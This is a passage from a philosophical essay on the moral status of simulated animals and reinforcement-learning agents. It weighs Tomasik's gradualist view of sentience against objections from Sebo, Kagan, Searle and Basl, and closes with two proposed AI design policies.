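A dog is made of atoms, which form molecules, cells and organs, while a game character is made of electrons in transistors, which form the logic gates that run the game's code. Each neuron or transistor does something simple, so if the dog has feelings, they come from the way a huge number of simple operations work together. The game character contains some operations of the same general sort, though far fewer and cruder ones. Tomasik concludes that the two differ only in degree, and he compares human sentience to a boulder and a game character's to a grain of sand.

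Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, makes a similar case for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to get more of a number called reward. The argument has four steps:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many operations relevant to well-being a mind carries out, and how complex they are.
2. Learning agents carry out simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
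3. Those operations affect how well things go for the agent.
4. Present-day learning agents therefore deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

He supports the first step with an argument from evolution. If sentience had appeared all at once, two completely unconscious parents must at some point have had a conscious child, although the child's brain hardly differed from theirs. This is a good reason to think that sentience developed gradually, but not that even the simplest organisms have some. Feathers presumably developed gradually too, and many animals, such as oysters, have none at all.

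The evidence for the second step comes from neuroscience. A common kind of learning agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, and corrects its estimates with this formula:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is its estimate for the situation it has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is its estimate for the new situation. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent expected 5, received 3, and expects 4 from here on. Then δ is 3 + 3.6 − 5 = 1.6. Things went better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate for the old situation. Neuroscientists have found that brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely match δ.

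However, Tomasik himself points out that dopamine isn't pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a signal means food is coming, its dopamine rises at the signal, but most of the pleasure comes from eating. So the best-established similarity between brains and these programs is in how they learn. Pleasure seems to correspond to r, which in a program is just a number that comes from outside. The third step therefore has less support than the second.

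Tomasik is right that a mechanical explanation of behaviour doesn't rule out feeling. Critics often say that we can read a program's rules and find no feeling in them, but he could answer that a complete description of a dog's neurons wouldn't mention feelings either. He thinks we tend to stop seeing something as a mind once we understand how it works, and notes that vivisectionists used to cut animals open without anaesthetic because they believed animals were "just machines". Still, a mechanical explanation isn't evidence of feeling either, and with dogs we have other evidence, such as their close relation to us.

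### What adds weight

Tomasik gives characters more weight if they are more complex, intelligent, goal-directed and adaptive, and if they respond to rewards and injuries. He also gives them more weight if they have some measure of how well they are doing, such as hit points, which many games use to track a character's remaining health. He cares more about this measure if it affects what many parts of the program do.

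Here is how three cases compare on these features.

| Feature | Prey in the example world | Simple learning agent | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals | Barely: it heads for the nearest grass in sight | Yes: it favours actions that it expects to bring reward | Yes: it finds food and mates |
| Has a measure of how well it is doing | An energy number, which doesn't affect where it moves | Reward, which affects later choices | Yes, in its brain's responses to reward and punishment |
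| Responds to harm | No | Only if harm lowers its reward | Yes |
| Learns from reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity | Four numbers and a few rules | Varies, but usually far below a fly's | About 100,000 neurons |

One of Tomasik's examples is even simpler than the example world. In *Squirrel Eat Squirrel*, a 396-line game from a programming textbook, the player's squirrel eats smaller squirrels, and larger ones injure it. The other squirrels move at random and do nothing to avoid damage. Tomasik says we could equally describe the player as a planet and the other squirrels as asteroids that it absorbs or that blast it apart.

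The case is slightly stronger for the prey in the example world, because it helps to think of them as looking for grass, but they don't flee or learn. Tomasik suggests that current game characters might be comparable to plants, and the prey would presumably rank near the bottom among such characters. PolyWorld's agents would rank higher, although their learning doesn't depend on reward.

### The arithmetic of small weights

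Even a tiny moral weight can add up, because computers can simulate so many deaths. Suppose the death of one simulated prey animal matters one millionth as much as the death of an insect. Then one billion such deaths matter as much as 1,000 insect deaths. A computer that simulated 1,000 deaths per second would reach a billion in under twelve days.

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the weight, and the result depends wholly on what we assume it to be.

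| Assumed weight of one simulated death, compared with an insect's | What one billion simulated deaths equal |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1,000,000 insect deaths |
| One millionth | 1,000 insect deaths |
| One billionth | 1 insect death |
| One trillionth | One thousandth of an insect death |
| Zero | Nothing |

The simulation is the same in every row.

Tomasik acknowledges this problem when he suggests that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a learning program each time they learn something, adding, "I'm making up this number". Since a computer can update a program thousands of times while a fly learns once, he concludes that the programs on a graduate student's laptop may matter about as much as one insect. If the laptop made 5,000 updates in that time, it would match a fly that mattered 5,000 times as much per update, but it would take 200,000 laptops to match a fly that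 mattered a billion times as much.

Even 1,000 insect deaths are few compared with the quadrillions of insects that people kill with insecticides each year, according to the philosopher Jeff Sebo in *Moral Circle Explosion*. Tomasik doesn't rank games or learning programs among today's most important moral problems. He worries more about what may happen if simulated creatures become much more numerous and sophisticated.

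The order of the calculation can matter as much as the weight. Some people believe that no number of very mild pains, such as pinpricks, adds up to anything serious. We could express this as a cut-off by counting only suffering above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose being eaten scores 9 for a prey animal and the animal's weight is one millionth. If we apply the cut-off first, the suffering counts, and each death adds 0.000009 to the total. If we multiply by the weight first, we get 0.000009, which is below 5, so no number of deaths adds anything.

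Tomasik prefers to apply the cut-off first. He thinks a game character's death is terrible for the character, because it would do almost anything to avoid dying if it could understand the choice. He gives the death a low weight only because the character is so simple. But the prey in the example world will walk up to a predator to reach the nearest grass, and nothing they do suggests that being eaten is a 9 for them. We also can't learn much by asking what they would want if they understood death, because a creature that understood death would be very different from them.

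### What "degree" could mean

A weight of one millionth could mean either that a simulated prey animal definitely has one millionth as much experience as an insect, or that there is a one in a million chance it has as much as an insect. Tomasik holds that sentience comes in degrees, but says people who think it is all or nothing should still give learning programs some chance of having it.

Sebo describes combining the two by multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were. A 1 per cent chance of having one ten-thousandth of an insect's experience would also give a weight of one millionth.

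The two meanings give the same total but describe very different situations. If each prey animal has a little experience, a billion deaths certainly do a little harm. If we are only unsure whether the prey have any experience, then presumably either all of them feel something or none of them does, because they all follow the same rules. There would then be a one in a million chance that the billion deaths were as bad as a billion insect deaths, and otherwise they would hurt nobody.

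Sebo discusses the view that we may ignore negligible risks. Someone who holds that view could ignore this risk, but couldn't use the same reason to dismiss a small harm that is certain. Sebo himself favours considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, and giving priority to those more likely to matter. He thinks nematode worms and plants have a low but non-zero probability of being sentient. He says we might be confident that simple artificial beings are not sentient now, but asks whether we can be certain.

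Moral status may also come in degrees. Peter Singer thinks equal suffering matters equally in any animal, so an elephant has a stronger claim than a mouse only if it can suffer more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the same suffering matters more in an elephant, because an elephant has a higher status. On a view like Kagan's, the simplicity of the simulated prey could reduce their moral weight twice. If they had one millionth of an insect's experience, and that experience mattered one millionth as much as an insect's, each death would matter one trillionth as much as an insect's. A billion deaths would matter one thousandth as much as one insect's.

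Tomasik regards consciousness as "an attribution we make", and says that he gives simple characters less moral weight because he has "a prejudice" in favour of complex and intelligent things. He compares asking whether a program is conscious to asking whether a flat rock is a table. We know everything about the rock, and only have to decide how to use the word.

This makes the arithmetic a record of how much someone has decided to care, so no discovery about the prey could show that one millionth was the wrong number. It also seems to get pain wrong. Calling a rock a table makes no difference to the rock, but a mouse with its leg in a trap is either in pain or not, whatever we call its condition, and the difference matters to the mouse. Tomasik would say that our sense of a further fact about whether the mouse is in pain is an illusion, but someone who doesn't share his view of consciousness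 has little reason to accept his weights.

### Thermostats and falling stones

If pursuing a goal in some minimal way brings a trace of sentience, it is hard to limit that trace to game characters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we can often predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and he calls a thermostat the simplest artefact for which this works. The philosopher John Searle insists on a real distinction between an animal's thirst and the "thirst" of a dry lawn. Without it, he says, we would have to accept that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth.

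Searle thinks this is absurd, but Tomasik accepts it as one of the main points of his essay. He has mixed feelings about how far down moral concern should go. Part of him thinks worrying about particles is a distraction from animals screaming in pain. But he can't find a natural place to draw the line between humans and bacteria, and he suspects the line may be very low.

Accepting a trace of sentience everywhere is consistent, but it gives us no special reason to care about simulated animals. Tomasik says that search engines also pursue goals, as do the parts of database software that look for the quickest way to answer a query. Someone who shut down the example world to spare the prey, then used the computer to search the web instead, might have done no good. Tomasik acknowledges that game characters don't necessarily deserve more concern than other software, and says he chose them partly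 because they are familiar and fun.

### Is a falling number hunger?

To decide whether we are harming the prey, we would also need to know which of their states are bad for them. It can't matter whether the number labelled "energy" goes up or down, even though the label makes a fall seem something like hunger, because we could rewrite the program to store 20 minus the energy. The new number would rise by 1 in each step and fall by 4 when the animal ate. The animal would split when the number was 10 or less, and the program would delete it at 20 or more. Every animal would move, breed and die exactly as before.

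A better approach is to look at what a state does. Tomasik gives the example of a simple program that switches between "hungry" and "full". When hungry, it eats any food available and becomes full, and when full, it ignores food. Even if we swapped the two labels, we could tell which state was which from the behaviour. We can't do this for the prey in the example world, because they head for grass whatever their energy is and have no state that makes them start or stop looking for food.

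Tomasik acknowledges that we always have to choose how to interpret a computation, but he thinks that usually only one interpretation isn't hopelessly contorted. He makes an exception for extremely simple systems, and the prey seem to be a good example, since they could just as easily be interpreted as firms.

Learning agents raise a similar problem, even though they have an explicit reward. Suppose an agent lives for exactly three steps and can choose a path with rewards of 0, 0 and −1 or a path with rewards of −1, −1 and −1. The totals are −1 and −3, so the first path is better. If the programmer adds 10 to every reward, the totals become 29 and 27. Every reward is now positive, but the first path is still better and the agent behaves as it did before. Tomasik thinks it would be absurd if this change turned suffering into happiness.

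The sign of the rewards would matter if the agent could end its life early. If it valued death at 0 and received only negative rewards, it would do best to die at once. With only positive rewards, it would do best to live as long as possible. But Tomasik objects that pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he would die. He finds it more plausible that pain is what an agent tries to avoid and pleasure is what it seeks. This distinction isn't always clear either, because a program that learns to balance a pole could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

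So we can't conclude from a weight of one millionth that running a simulation does harm. We would also need to know whether the animals' lives contained more suffering than pleasure, and for animals as simple as the prey, there may be no answer.

### Alien microbes

Simulated organisms that feel nothing could still matter morally if life matters without sentience. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel imagine explorers finding microbes on another planet. Most people kill bacteria with antibiotics without hesitation, but we wouldn't destroy these microbes so casually. One explanation is that they would be useful to science. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it is also reasonable to believe that the microbes would be valuable in themselves.

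They add that the microbes might turn out to be artificial, perhaps left behind by an earlier intelligent species. That wouldn't obviously make them less valuable. Artificial life on Earth might then have the same kind of value, depending on what makes the alien microbes valuable. If they are valuable because they are unique, complex and remarkable, some artificial organisms or ecosystems could be valuable for the same reasons.

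Many people would think it wrong to sterilise the planet for fun, even if scientists had already learned everything they could from its microbes. But many would also think it wrong to burn a unique painting that nobody would ever see again, and few believe we owe anything to paintings. Uniqueness may give us a reason to preserve a thing without making it morally considerable, which requires that it matter for its own sake.

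Uniqueness is also a stronger reason to preserve a kind of organism than to preserve any one member of it. Deleting one program from Tierra would destroy very little that was unique, especially if someone had saved a copy. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel mention that individuals might be less valuable if they are easy to copy, though they find this idea troubling because someone could apply it to people. The example world is neither complex nor remarkable, and anyone can recreate it from seven short rules. Its prey don't seem to be alive either, so this argument gives little reason to protect them.

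### The interests of machines

Another argument for the moral importance of things without feelings is that some of them have interests. The philosopher John Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, distinguishes two kinds. Psychological interests require the ability to have attitudes, such as liking or disliking. A conscious being that only saw colours and had no attitude to them would have no psychological interests. "Teleo" interests require only parts and processes that work towards certain ends. Acid is bad for a maple tree in this sense because it stops the tree from surviving and reproducing.

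Basl explains a tree's ends by natural selection. A heart is for pumping blood, not for making rhythmic noises, because selection favoured hearts that pumped it. Machines have ends too, because designers give their parts purposes. He concludes that if organisms without feelings have teleo interests, so do machines without feelings.

The obvious objection is that a machine's ends belong to the people who built it. Basl replies that farmers plant corn for their own use, but a drought is still bad for the corn, even in an abandoned field. Similarly, a promotion can benefit someone whose parents influenced their choice of career. This won't convince people who think a thing's good comes from its autonomy, because corn, unlike an abandoned car, keeps itself alive after its owner has gone.

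Basl's account gives a mixed result for the prey. Selection has favoured longer sight because it helps prey find grass, so finding grass seems to be in their interest and being caught seems to be against it. But the programmer also included prey to feed the predators, so being caught frustrates one of the prey's ends and fulfils another.

Basl thinks teleo interests make almost no practical difference, because legitimate psychological interests always outweigh them. He imagines biologists who could learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing and then destroying a million trees, and he thinks this would be permissible if it had no other bad effects. He admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. If he is right, wanting to see how a simulation turns out is a good enough reason to run it, however many simulated deaths it involves.

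Basl also considers the possibility that current machines have attitudes. He thinks we would be excused for harming them, because we would have no idea what they liked or disliked and so couldn't take their attitudes into account. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for people who could have avoided the situation. If I build a device with two buttons and know that one may hurt somebody, not knowing which one doesn't excuse me for building it. Basl thinks a ban on machine research would be too restrictive until we have good reason to believe we are creating the basis for consciousness.

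### Two design policies

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend a more limited restriction, the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, under which we should avoid creating AIs if it is unclear whether they would deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. Otherwise we might unknowingly and grossly mistreat beings that have the moral status of people. Sebo points out that including too much in our moral concern is also dangerous, because we may put objects ahead of beings that have feelings.

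This policy doesn't apply to today's simple simulations, because the prey in the example world clearly don't deserve to be treated like people. Even Tomasik gives such things only a tiny weight. If we extended the policy to anything whose moral status was at all unclear, it would rule out the example world for anyone who took Tomasik seriously, and probably thermostats too. But as it stands, the policy would permit any number of simulated animals that clearly mattered less than people, even if their combined moral weight was large.

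Under the other policy, the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, designers should make artificial systems that evoke fitting emotions in ordinary users. Companies could profit from violating it in either direction. They might sell companions that people fall in love with but that have no feelings, or give a being with real feelings a dull interface so that users don't care how they treat it.

This policy does apply to simple simulations, because people respond emotionally even to those. Crowds cheered for Wa-Tor's sharks. A designer following the policy wouldn't make the prey in the example world scream when caught.

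To apply the policy precisely, we would have to know what the prey deserve, which is in dispute, but the dispute makes little practical difference here. The death of one of the prey calls for no sympathy if they feel nothing, and for too little to notice if it matters one millionth as much as the death of an insect. A plain dot that disappears from the screen would suit either view.
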